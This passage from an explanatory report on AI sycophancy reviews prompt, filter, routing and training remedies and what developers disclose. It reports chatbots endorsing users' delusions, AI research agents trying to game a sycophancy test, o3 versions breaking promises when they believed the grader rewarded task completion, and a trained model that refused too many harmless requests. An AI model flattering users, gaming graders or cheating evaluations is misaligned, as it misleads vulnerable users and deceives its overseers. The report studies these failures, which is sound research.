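The last method probably works best because the model that answers never sees the user's opinion. Similarly, the bot in the simulation by Chandra and colleagues can flatter only a view the user has voiced. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped less than the plain instruction.

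That instruction was only a few words long, so a fuller one might have worked better. The questions also had no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether rewriting makes replies more accurate. Rewriting can also remove information the model needs. For example, turning "I think I should stop my tablets because they make me dizzy" into "Should people stop taking their tablets?" leaves out the dizziness. Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rewriting could subtly change what a user means, particularly on medical topics. In a long conversation, the system would also have to handle the opinions in earlier messages.

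### Telling the model to resist

An instruction can make a model less sycophantic but also more hesitant. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested Qwen, Doubao and DeepSeek on questions drawn from web searches, with the user stating a wrong belief. Telling the models not to be sycophantic reduced how often this belief turned correct answers into wrong ones, but by 6.5 percentage points at most.

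The instruction also affected answers that had been correct despite the user's mistake. With step-by-step reasoning off, DeepSeek changed 21.8% of these answers to uncertain ones, and Doubao changed 20.9%. Reasoning made these changes less common in all three models. But with reasoning on, the instruction turned about 20% of Qwen's and Doubao's uncertain answers into wrong ones.

### Checking for a delusion before replying

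Aquilina and colleagues tested seven alternatives to a minimal system prompt on the four open models that had handled delusional users badly. In most of these alternatives, the model first wrote an assessment of the user or advice to itself, which the researchers added to the system prompt before the model replied.

The only alternative that significantly reduced how far the models confirmed delusions was having the model check whether the user held delusional beliefs and then recommend how to respond. Its effect was significantly larger in conversations with delusional users than in the matching ones without delusions, with an odds ratio of 0.40. The check alone and a standing safety prompt gave ratios of 0.68 and 0.60, which could have been due to chance.

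Asking the model to rate the user's distress cut the odds of a reply that enabled harm by 64% when no delusion was present, but had almost no effect when one was (odds ratio 0.36 × 2.69, or about 0.97). Asking for a summary of the conversation lowered the odds that the model would urge the user to seek help by 39%. It also appeared to increase agreement with delusions, perhaps because the summary repeated them. Chatbots that store summaries of past conversations as memory could have the same problem.

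The successful method depends on the model recognising delusions, and some of the models that most needed the method were bad at this. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 62% of the messages from users who were distressed but not delusional, while OLMo 3 7B missed most of the real delusions. Part of the measured benefit may also come from differences in what the simulated users said, because they reacted to each reply and the conversations soon diverged.

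### Filters that watch the conversation

A separate classifier could check conversations instead. When it flags one, the system could add guidance to the prompt, switch to another model or alert a human reviewer before the chatbot confirms the user's belief again. *AI Psychosis* (2026) uses a lighter version, which gives the chatbot a numerical score for how delusional the user's latest message appears and leaves the reply up to it.

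Researchers quoted by Stanford University (2026) suggest that developers add such detection filters, but acknowledge that privacy concerns could be an obstacle. The filter has to scan people's most personal conversations to work.

Spirals are also hard to flag reliably because they are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a classifier caught every one of these and wrongly flagged only 1% of other messages, it would still raise about 100 false alarms for each correct one. That rate would be tolerable if a flag only prompted a mild response, such as giving the model more careful guidance, but not if it called in a human reviewer or ended the chat.

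Waiting for a pattern would reduce the false alarms. A system that watched for long runs of agreement would have had plenty to detect in Allan Brooks's conversations. It would still misjudge some people, such as a novelist who spends weeks writing in the voice of a prophet. It would also act late, because little would set the user apart from millions of others at first. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) divides a spiral into four phases, and in the first the user is typically doing some everyday task, perhaps while mentioning loneliness or anxiety.

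### Switching to another model

Some models respond to the same delusional conversation far better than others. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts from the chat logs of 18 people who had been through delusional spirals. They had another model reply to each user message, and GPT-5.1 judged the reply. They discarded each reply before continuing with the original transcript, so the test shows what would happen if another model took over for one turn.

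In the original transcripts, the chatbots showed the delusional behaviours that the test looks for, such as endorsing a delusion, at a rate of 86.2%. GPT-5.4's rate was 15.6%. But much of that improvement arises because the researchers picked excerpts where the chatbot had behaved badly, so almost any second attempt would look better. GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, had a rate of 50.3% when they ran it again. The difference of about 35 percentage points between that rate and GPT-5.4's is a fairer estimate of what switching models would achieve.

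Switching models could also make matters worse, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 64.1%. Qwen3.5-9B did better than GPT-5.4 on delusions, at 12.8%, but it discouraged users from harming themselves or others in only 5.0% of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. A system that chose its backup model by the delusion score alone would pick one that rarely intervenes in a crisis. Choosing the newest or largest model isn't a safe rule either, because neither age nor size reliably predicted better behaviour.

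The test can't show how a user would react to the change, because the new model's replies never entered the conversation. According to *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, the delusion often comes to centre on the chatbot itself. Someone who believes her chatbot is alive could take a sudden change in its manner as proof that its makers are silencing it, or she could move to a different service.

*Ask Don't Tell* also found large differences between models. The odds of a higher sycophancy score were about 79% lower for GPT-5's replies than for GPT-4o's, nearly as large an effect as that of the best rewriting method. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o in 20-turn conversations in the ordinary ChatGPT app.

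These gains came without changing any model's weights, but they are weak evidence that developers don't need to correct sycophancy in training. A router can only send a user to a safer model if one already exists, and models differ largely because of how their developers trained them.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* also found that the same models behaved very differently in the app and through the API, which programmers use to access a model directly. Most research uses the API, so these remedies could have larger or smaller effects in the products people use than studies have measured.

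### Shorter sessions, less memory and breaks

Longer histories make some harmful behaviour more likely. Moore and colleagues measured how often chatbots failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts. The rate rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when they added 350 earlier messages to the conversation. Only long conversations have that many earlier messages, and those conversations may have been worse from the start, so the added messages may not account for the whole rise.

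The team also estimated the effect of conversation length separately from the effect of how often the chatbot had already shown the behaviour. Each extra 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about four percentage points and relational behaviour, such as expressing romantic feelings, by about six. Attempts to discourage harm fell by about four points. Length had no clear effect on sycophancy, so shorter sessions might make a chatbot less likely to join in a delusion without making it less sycophantic.

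Limiting session length or the chatbot's memory removes the chatbot's earlier claims, which seem to keep spirals going in the real logs. But the user remembers what she has come to believe and can restate it in the first message of a new chat. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, naive users still spiral even though the bot has no memory and responds only to the view the user has just voiced.

A break reminder acts on the user instead, but in the simulation a pause changes nothing unless she learns something during it. Suppose the bot flatters her half the time and she is 92% sure that the flu shot is unsafe. On average, ten more replies increase the number by which misleading reports exceed accurate ones by about three. Ten outside facts of the same quality would reduce that number by only two, so she would need about 16 of them to offset the ten replies.

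A break helps her far more if she uses it to consult a better source. Suppose she trusts her doctor to be right 95% of the time. If the doctor tells her the shot is safe, her odds on the falsehood fall by a factor of 19, and her belief in it drops from 92% to about 37%. That is well below the 60% tipping point, so even the sycophantic chatbot would then tend to move her towards the truth. The most useful reminder would suggest checking the claim with somebody else as well as taking a break.

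### Warning the user

Warnings are meant to turn a naive user into an informed one, and Chandra and colleagues expect them to reduce spirals but not end them. The informed user in their simulation keeps re-estimating how often the bot flatters her, but real people may settle on a rough guess and stick to it. The table uses the simulation's rules to show how accurate that guess has to be, assuming that the bot flatters in half of its replies and the user never revises her estimate.

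| How often she thinks the bot flatters her | Belief beyond which the conversation tends to make her surer of the falsehood |
|---|---|
| Never | 60% |
| 10% of replies | 63% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 30% | 76% |
| 50% (correct) | No such point |

Expecting a little flattery protects a user hardly any better than expecting none. A notice that a chatbot "may sometimes be too agreeable" could easily leave her expecting flattery only 10% of the time. The notice would be more useful if it included how often the chatbot agrees with people who are wrong.

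People can also be influenced by flattery they recognise. United Nations University's *the echo chamber in your pocket* quotes one of the researchers behind the experiments on quarrels, who says that users know chatbots flatter them but don't realise it makes them more self-centred. In those experiments, an AI label lowered trust in a reply but did not clearly reduce its influence. The label was not a warning about sycophancy, but the result suggests that making people suspicious may not be enough. The article also says that flattery can look like neutral analysis. A user watching for gushing compliments may miss it.

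Online discussions of ChatGPT showed that users who do notice flattery react to it in different ways. Those who find it irritating may discount the praise or ask for a blunter style, while those who use the chatbot for comfort may want more flattery. A warning would teach the second group nothing new, because they have already noticed the flattery.

### Long conversations and the burden on users

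Much of the evidence for these remedies comes from single replies or short simulated chats, while Brooks's spiral lasted three weeks. A correction given once is unlikely to keep working that long, since Luthra found that models returned to affirming delusions within a few turns. Developers can instead repeat the correction throughout the conversation. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) placed its instructions against sycophancy before the user's follow-up messages, and Aquilina and colleagues had success with a delusion check that ran before every reply. But their conversations lasted only 16 turns, and even with the check, the models recommended seeking help to delusional users less often than to users without delusions.

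Rewriting, filters and repeated checks put the work on the developer, who has to pay for extra processing and take responsibility for mistakes. Warnings, break reminders and the advice to ask questions instead of stating opinions leave the work to the user. That advice is free and probably good for most people. But the models in Dubois and colleagues' experiment were most sycophantic towards users who said they were convinced, and people who are convinced have little reason to turn their opinion into a question.

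## Which changes to training have been tried, and how well do they work?

Several kinds of retraining make models less likely to accept a user's factual mistakes, usually with little loss of knowledge. The gains are less certain for social sycophancy. Most tests involve a single question or a conversation of a few turns. Retraining could also make a model less likely to accept a correction when the user is right.

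### Examples in which the user's opinion is irrelevant

An early remedy was to train the model on many examples in which the user's opinion had no bearing on the right answer. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind built such examples from 17 public datasets. For instance, if a dataset labeled the sentence "this movie is great" as positive, they could write a true claim (the sentence is positive) and a false one (it is not). They then invented a user, such as a 69-year-old linguistics professor, who agreed with the claim in some examples and disagreed in others, and trained the model to give the correct answer either way.

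Before training, the team asked the model about each claim without including the user's opinion, and dropped every claim it got wrong. A model that doesn't know whether a claim is true cannot learn from it that the truth is independent of the user's opinion, and may only learn to guess. A model with 62 billion parameters did almost perfectly on the team's arithmetic test after training with this filter, but behaved erratically after training without it.

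In that test, a user claiming to be a mathematics professor agreed that 1 + 1 = 956446. Before the training, Google's Flan-PaLM models tended to agree with the user, although all but the smallest almost always rejected such sums when no user endorsed them. Afterwards, the three larger models nearly always rejected the false sums, even though the new training examples contained no mathematics. The smallest model got worse and agreed with all the false sums.

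The training also made the models repeat the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often on questions with no right answer, such as political ones. Earlier training to follow instructions had made the smallest model repeat users' views 26.0% more often, and the new examples reversed only about a third of that increase. The method took only 20 minutes to six hours on Google's chips. The tests were all single multiple-choice questions, so they did not measure sycophancy in praise, personal advice or long conversations.

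### Rewards that penalise agreement

Extra examples leave the original reward in place, so later training could bring the agreement back. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia propose correcting the reward instead. They want a model as close as possible to what ordinary RLHF would produce, but that agrees with false beliefs no more often than it did before training. They show that subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing replies produces this model.

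For a single prompt, the size of the penalty follows from the RLHF formula given earlier. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among the original model's agreeing replies and $m_0$ the average among its correcting replies, where $r$ is a reply's score and $\beta$ is the penalty constant. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$. Subtracting $c$ from the score of every agreeing reply divides those odds by $e^{c/\beta}$, so agreement stays at its original level if

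$$c = \beta \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

No penalty is needed if $m_1$ is no larger than $m_0$. In the Greenland example, agreeing replies scored 0.2 higher, and training with a constant of 0.1 raised agreement from 30% to 76%. The formula gives a penalty of 0.2, which brings agreement back to 30%. A penalty of 0.1 would leave it at 54%, and one of 0.3 would lower it to 14%, so modest errors in the penalty have large effects.

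The correction must also account for how hard the developer trains. In the earlier example, raters slightly preferred agreement in most cases but strongly opposed it in dangerous ones. Strong training raised agreement to about 74%, and the formula gives a penalty of 0.19, even though agreeing replies had the lower average score, which would suggest that no penalty is needed.

This method stops training from adding sycophancy, but it doesn't remove what was already there. It also needs a reliable way to detect agreement and to tell when the user is wrong. Suppose a user is right, the original model agrees with her 70% of the time, and agreeing replies deservedly score 0.2 higher. Ordinary training would raise agreement to about 95%. If a developer subtracted 0.2 from the score of every agreeing reply, agreement would stay at 70%, and the model would still contradict her in 30% of its replies.

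OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic by scoring replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal, according to the model's system card. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score was 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the reward. Dubois and colleagues also found a large difference between the two models in their own tests.

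### Teaching the same answer with and without the hint

Sycophantic models often answer correctly when the user states no opinion, so a developer can use those answers as training targets. This is the idea behind consistency training, which Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested at Google DeepMind. The simpler version has three steps:

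1. The model answers a plain question, such as "What is 2 + 2? (A) 5, (B) 4".
2. The developer adds a hint, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?"
3. The developer trains the model to give its original answer to the question with the hint.

A second version trains the model's internal state instead of its replies. As the model reads a question, each layer produces a set of numbers called activations. The developer records them for the plain question and then trains the model to produce similar ones for the question with the hint, by minimising

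$$\text{average over } t, l \text{ of } \left\lVert h_{t,l}(\text{hint}) - h^{0}_{t,l}(\text{plain}) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $h_{t,l}$ is the activation at position $t$ and layer $l$, and $h^0$ comes from the model before training. The average covers the final stretch of text that the two prompts share.

The table shows how often each model resisted a wrong suggestion, with its score on the same knowledge test without suggestions in brackets.

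| Model | Before | After training on replies | After training on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% (61.0%) | 61.7% (61.6%) | 64.0% (58.6%) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% (76.9%) | 80.0% (78.7%) | 82.4% (77.7%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% (65.9%) | 74.0% (66.0%) | 73.3% (66.5%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% (81.4%) | 79.5% (82.3%) | 80.1% (83.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% (90.3%) | 89.2% (89.1%) | 86.7% (87.8%) |

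The four open Gemma models improved by about 10 to 15 percentage points, mostly without losing knowledge. Gemini, the commercial model, had less room to improve. Training on replies reduced the share of wrong suggestions it accepted from 14.0% to 10.8%, while training on activations made no clear difference.

Results depend on which model writes the target answers. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, its knowledge score fell from 90.3% to 66.4% and it accepted more wrong suggestions than before. Direct preference optimisation, with Gemini's answer to the plain question as the preferred reply and its answer to the hinted question as the rejected one, also lowered its resistance to wrong suggestions, to 73.0%. The same technique had worked better than any other on the smallest Gemma model, so success on a small model is weak evidence that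 a technique will work on a large one.

A more basic limitation of the experiment is that the user suggested a wrong answer in every training pair and every sycophancy test, so a model that had merely learned to avoid whatever the user suggested would have scored well. Wei and colleagues' invented users were sometimes right, which makes that shortcut less useful. Irpan and colleagues warn that their models might learn to ignore too much, although they found no sign of this in the knowledge scores. The experiment used only multiple-choice questions and did not test social sycophancy or extended conversation.

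Consistency training can also make a bad habit more stable. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave open models various faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including both of Irpan and colleagues' versions. To make models sycophantic, they trained them on arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it. The models then also confirmed wrong answers, for example that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6).

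Consistency training reduced this sycophancy in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method, and more often increased it. The same methods generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Africa and Mani argue that consistency training weakens faults that appear on some similar prompts but not others, and strengthens faults that are stable. Some of their methods have the model choose its most confident reply or revise its own draft, and neither helps if the model is confidently sycophantic. This does not explain as well why the versions that start from a plain question also did badly. Their models had been made sycophantic on purpose, so ordinary chatbots may respond differently.

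### Steering the model while it trains

Researchers can also directly alter the internal features associated with sycophancy. In 2025, Anthropic researchers described persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. The vector for sycophancy is the difference between the model's average activations when it writes sycophantic replies and when it writes other replies. Subtracting this vector from a trained model's activations as it writes makes the model less sycophantic.

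During training, the developer does the opposite and adds the vector. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the model then doesn't need to move in that direction to fit the data. Suppose some new training data would shift a model three units towards sycophancy. If the vector supplies those three units, the weights can fit the data without learning the shift. When the developer removes the vector after training, the model is no more sycophantic than before. If the vector supplied only two units, the model would still learn the third.

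This makes the technique better suited to preventing new sycophancy than to removing sycophancy a model already has. The developer also has to find the right direction, and one found from agreement on facts may not cover excessive emotional validation.

Steering a finished model away from sycophancy may not require a vector made specially for that purpose. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used vectors for general roles such as a sceptic or a judge. The best of them reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built vector in a Gemma model and 98% as much in a Qwen model. The sceptic and judge vectors introduced no errors on 16 factual questions, but the study did not test whether the models kept their general abilities. The steering strength had to be tuned for each task.

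### AI agents as researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods. The agents worked on ten faults, including sycophancy, using Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed methods and trained the model for about 30 minutes at a time. A separate program scored each attempt. The agents knew which tests it used but never saw the questions, and they could not train the model on answers from a stronger model.

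Three tests measured whether the model gave in to a user's stated belief, slanted its feedback on the user's work, or wrongly took the writer's side in Reddit disputes. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. They combined the three results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no progress. They then repeated the search with limits on what the agents could change:

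| What the agents could change | Gap closed overall | Feedback on work | Reddit disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of examples from public datasets | 6.0% | 41.0% | 1.5% |
| Any examples, including ones the model wrote | 4.5% | 37.0% | 1.1% |
| Any examples, plus training to match a copy of the model | 18.7% | 61.9% | 12.9% |
| Any permitted method | 26.4% | 67.7% | 33.3% |

Overpraise was much easier to reduce than other forms of sycophancy. The overall score of 26.4% implies that even the best method closed less than a tenth of the gap on factual questions. Social sycophancy barely changed when the agents could only supply examples for the model to imitate, but it fell substantially when they could also change the training objective. This shows that one training run can reduce both factual and social sycophancy. It does not show that a remedy for factual sycophancy carries over to social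 sycophancy, because the agents were targeting the Reddit test directly.

In the best method, the agents steered a copy of the model away from the direction associated with sycophancy, then trained the original to match the copy's probabilities for each next piece of text. There was only one search per set of limits, so small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between the first two rows and the last is large.

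For all ten faults, models trained with the best method also beat the untrained models on tests whose scores the agents had not been trying to improve. For sycophancy, this was a test of false assumptions in which the user kept pushing back. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also invented scenarios and talked to the models for one, three or five turns. The trained models did better for almost every fault and conversation length. But a model trained with another sycophancy method, which had scored higher on the original three tests, barely beat the untrained model in these conversations. Even the longest conversations were also much shorter than some delusional spirals, which run to thousands of messages.

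Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, whose ideas covered seven of the ten faults. For each of these faults, the agents' best method beat the researchers' ideas. The comparison favours the agents, because they could test and revise about 150 methods, while each researcher had up to eight hours to write a proposal and could not test it.

### What happens in larger models

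Reducing sycophancy conflicted more sharply with staying helpful in larger models. Chen and colleagues had 12 agents spend a week training GLM-4-32B against ten faults at once, including one labelled "sycophancy or delusion". The best version that passed all the team's checks closed 16.7% of the gap on that fault and 14.2% on emotional reliance. Another version closed 64.5% and 30.2% of those gaps, but the team rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests.

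The rejected version averaged 1.87 for unnecessary refusals, above the limit of about 1.02, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 5 means being too cautious about an ambiguous request. Some developers might accept that score in exchange for a large reduction in sycophancy. In a parallel run on Qwen2.5-72B, excessive refusals were again the most common reason for rejection.

In another experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model reached a combined score of 65% on the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This suggests that a large commercial model can be trained against such faults without much data. The combined score does not show how much sycophancy fell, and the researchers did not test whether the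 improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

In the experiments on small models, the models mostly kept their knowledge and mathematical ability, but their ability to follow detailed instructions fell for all ten faults. These drops were within the statistical margin, but the test was so small that it could reliably reject a method only if its score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points.

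The agents also tried to cheat in 2.4% of attempts. One planned to train on prompts that copied the format of a sycophancy test, reasoning that "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording. The researchers caught and excluded these attempts. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry more about unintentional errors that neither people nor agents notice, which could leave developers falsely confident that a model is safe. That risk is greatest where success is hard to measure. For example, it's harder to specify how much sympathy a grieving user should get than to test whether a model accepts an incorrect sum.

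### When the user is right

Suppose a chatbot says that a town's library opened in 1911, and the user replies, "I'm standing in front of it, and the plaque says 1934." The chatbot should accept the correction, or at least say that the plaque is better evidence than its own memory. A chatbot trained too hard against agreeing with users might insist on 1911. It would do well on a test in which every user is wrong, but it would be less accurate than one that accepted the correction.

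Shapira and colleagues found signs of this problem in remedies that do not involve retraining. They measured how often models accepted answers suggested by a user and by a trustworthy source, such as an expert or a textbook. In half the questions, the model had started with a wrong answer and the suggestion was correct. System prompts against sycophancy made models less willing to accept suggestions from either, although the prompts mentioned only the user. The correlation between the two reductions was 0.87 across the commercial models and 0.90 across the open models, where the team also tried steering.

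These results don't show that retraining must also reduce sycophancy and useful updating together. Because prompts and steering did so, Shapira and colleagues think that separating the two will probably require targeted training. Yao and colleagues' comparison of open models also gave no reason to think that a single training recipe couldn't teach a model both to resist empty objections and to accept good evidence.

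How well training works could depend on the choice of examples. Africa and Mani's models were trained on examples in which users were always right, and they learned to confirm wrong answers. Examples in which users are always wrong could teach models to reject correct answers. A better training set would include users who are right, users who are wrong, and users who bring evidence of varying quality.

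Chen and colleagues' agents used a similar approach against deception in another small model. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the statement they contained was true or false. The model learned to build on the true statement and correct the false one, so it could not succeed by contradicting everything. The method that included these pairs closed 82% of the gap on the deception tests. It has not been shown to work as well on sycophancy, but the pairs could be adapted by having the user make the statements.

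It is less clear whether retraining makes chatbots less warm. Wei, Irpan and Chen's teams checked whether the retrained models had lost knowledge, among other things, but not whether people found them colder. The accuracy-first chatbot in Naveed and Fain's experiment did seem less respectful to users, but that came from an instruction rather than from training. Aquilina and colleagues' results for GPT-5.5 suggest that a model can be both safe and kind, but don't show which part of its training made it so.

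### Learning to please the grader

Rewarding a model for avoiding sycophancy might teach it to judge claims on their merits, or it might only teach it to give the answers its grader favors. In the second case, the model would still be sycophantic, but toward the grader instead of the user. The two kinds of model could behave identically during training, but they would differ once the context suggested that nobody was grading or that the grader wanted something else.

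Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell these possibilities apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which stated that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained another copy on documents which stated that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted tasks finished.

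Each copy then received a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

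The late version was honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty, and mostly dishonest when it believed that only the leadership did. The same pattern appeared in a second test, which gave the models a reason to falsify records. In tests of programming style, the later versions also followed the grader's supposed preferences more often than the early one did. When the documents described a conflict between users' and the leadership's preferences, how often the models sided with each changed comparatively little between versions, so the models had not simply become more responsive to any authority.

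A model trained against sycophancy could learn to disagree politely in conversations that resemble its training but still flatter people elsewhere. Ordinary tests might miss this, because a model that tries to please graders would also try to do well on tests. The concern is most serious for long, intimate conversations, which least resemble the short exchanges in most sycophancy tests.

However, Højmark and colleagues did not test a reward designed to reduce sycophancy. Their evidence comes from programming tasks and a single training run, and they had to train the false beliefs into the models. They also note that a model may pursue its grader's approval in some settings but not others.

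The objection also applies to the training that makes chatbots sycophantic. A reward based on users' ratings already teaches a model to please users, so leaving that training unchanged doesn't avoid the problem. Developers can rely less on graders by using consistency training or examples with known answers, where the model learns to imitate a fixed reply instead of learning whatever scores well. But most commercial models also go through a lot of reinforcement learning, which could teach them to please graders anyway.

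Another partial remedy is inoculation prompting. If a reward is likely to encourage an unwanted behaviour, the developer tells the model during training that the behaviour is acceptable in that setting. The model is then less likely to learn that earning rewards means defying its developers. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence that this helps but can still leave models behaving badly in other situations.

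Shapira and colleagues found that a user's false claim sways models about as much when only a private grader will see the answer as when the user will. This offers some reassurance about current models, but it doesn't show what a model would learn from a reward against sycophancy. Højmark and colleagues' method could test that directly. Researchers would give one copy of the trained model documents in which the grader rewards candour, and give another copy documents in which the grader rewards validation. If the second copy went back to flattering users, the training would have taught the model to do what the grader rewards.

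## What do developers now promise, measure and disclose?

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly promise that their chatbots will not flatter people, and they train their models with that aim. They disclose much less about the results. Anthropic scores its models for sycophancy with a tool that anyone can run. OpenAI gave a sycophancy score for GPT-5 in 2025, but its system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety report published with that model in September 2026, covers mental health and emotional reliance and has no section on sycophancy.

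### The written promises

OpenAI publishes its rules for the assistant in the Model Spec and explains the document's purpose in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Under these rules, the assistant is there to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". It can sympathise with someone's view on a factual question, but it should not change its answer to match. In October 2025 OpenAI added guidance on delusions and mania, under which the model should acknowledge a user's feelings without reinforcing false ideas. The weaker models in Aquilina and colleagues' experiment failed to do this.

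Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues at Anthropic wrote the constitution that describes the character the company wants Claude to have. They want Claude to be "diplomatically honest" and not "dishonestly diplomatic", and they treat a deliberately vague answer given to placate someone as a breach of honesty. They also don't want Claude to encourage people to use or rely on it more than is good for them.

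Both documents require much more than factual accuracy. A chatbot that got every fact right but told the man with the plot hole that his story was stunning would break both sets of rules. Both companies also use the rules in training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained the model on a large and varied set of examples of how the Model Spec applies, and taught it how to respond to signs of mental health problems.

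Google made a shorter promise when it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, saying the model would tell people what they need to hear and not just what they want to hear. That month, xAI reported sycophancy rates of 7% for its Grok 4 model and 19–23% for the newer Grok 4.1 on a test of whether a user's mistaken hint changes the model's answer. Meta's researchers have proposed a careful measure of inappropriate agreement, but their paper is not a commitment about Meta's products.

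### How OpenAI tests long conversations

OpenAI's most relevant tests use simulated users designed to be difficult. The conversation depends on what the model writes, so the tests can reveal problems that a single reply would not. They cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and the score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all three areas. Two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, did about as well as the models they replaced.

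A score per message can make a long conversation look safer than it is. The table shows how often a conversation would contain at least one unsafe reply if every reply carried the same independent risk:

| Share of messages that are safe | At least one unsafe reply in 20 | At least one unsafe reply in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2% | 18% |
| 99% | 18% | 87% |
| 95% | 64% | almost certain |

In real spirals, a chatbot that has endorsed a delusion once tends to do so again, so the risk in each reply depends on the earlier ones. Fewer conversations would then go wrong than the table suggests, but those that did would go worse. A single percentage doesn't show whether a model fails occasionally with everyone or completely with a few people.

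The tests also miss ordinary sycophancy. A model could pass all three and still praise every business plan it read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, lists a further test, MentalHealthBench, but it is also about mental health.

OpenAI reports factual errors separately, using conversations in which people had flagged a mistake. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors in these than GPT-5.6 Sol. These conversations are a reasonable test of hallucination but a poor test of sycophancy, because people can only flag mistakes they notice, and someone who is pleased to hear that his theory of time travel is correct is unlikely to flag the answer.

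Targeted work can raise this kind of score quickly. Between August and October 2025, OpenAI raised GPT-5's score for avoiding emotional reliance from 0.507 to 0.976, and its mental health score from 0.273 to 0.926. But it had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so, as with the excerpts in *DelusionEval*, almost any new version would have scored better. OpenAI had also combined training with measures outside the model, such as reminders to take a break and rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models. The scores don't show how much each measure contributed to people's safety.

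Outsiders cannot repeat most of these tests, because the tests depend on private conversations, simulated users and OpenAI's own grading. OpenAI warns that its tests and graders change, so scores from different system cards are generally not comparable. The 2025 score of 0.926 therefore can't serve as a baseline for GPT-6 Astra.

### How Anthropic scores flattery

Anthropic measures sycophancy and "encouragement of user delusion" with Petri, a program in which one model plays the user and another grades the conversation. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) explains that the scores run from 1 to 10, where lower is better, and combine how often a behaviour occurs with how severe it is. An average of 1.5 could come from a model that scored 2 in half its conversations and 1 in the rest, or from one that scored 10 in one of every 18 conversations and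 1 in the rest, which would be far more dangerous.

In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same as earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and noticeably better than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. But Anthropic's expert testers found it prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback", a criticism Anthropic published alongside the scores. OpenAI's testers had likewise sensed a problem with the GPT-4o update even though its scores looked good.

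Anthropic also checks for the opposite of sycophancy, "wet blanket" replies that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. It found Claude Sonnet 5 "markedly improved" on sycophancy compared with Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to wet blanket replies. Reporting both results shows whether a model has merely become more disagreeable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports mixed results on user wellbeing compared with Mythos 5.

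Anthropic's hardest published test of sycophancy gives a model a real conversation in which an earlier Claude was sycophantic, and checks whether the model changes course. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 did so 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. The company attributed Haiku's better result to training that emphasised pushback, which its testers sometimes found excessive, and saw a trade-off between warmth and avoiding sycophancy. These models are now old, but the test is closer to a spiral than tests that start a new conversation. A model can do well in a new conversation and still fail to correct one that has already gone wrong.

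Outsiders can use Petri because it is open source, but they would need the same instructions and grading model to reproduce Anthropic's figures. The UK AI Security Institute used a version of Petri to test GPT-6 Astra for faults other than sycophancy.

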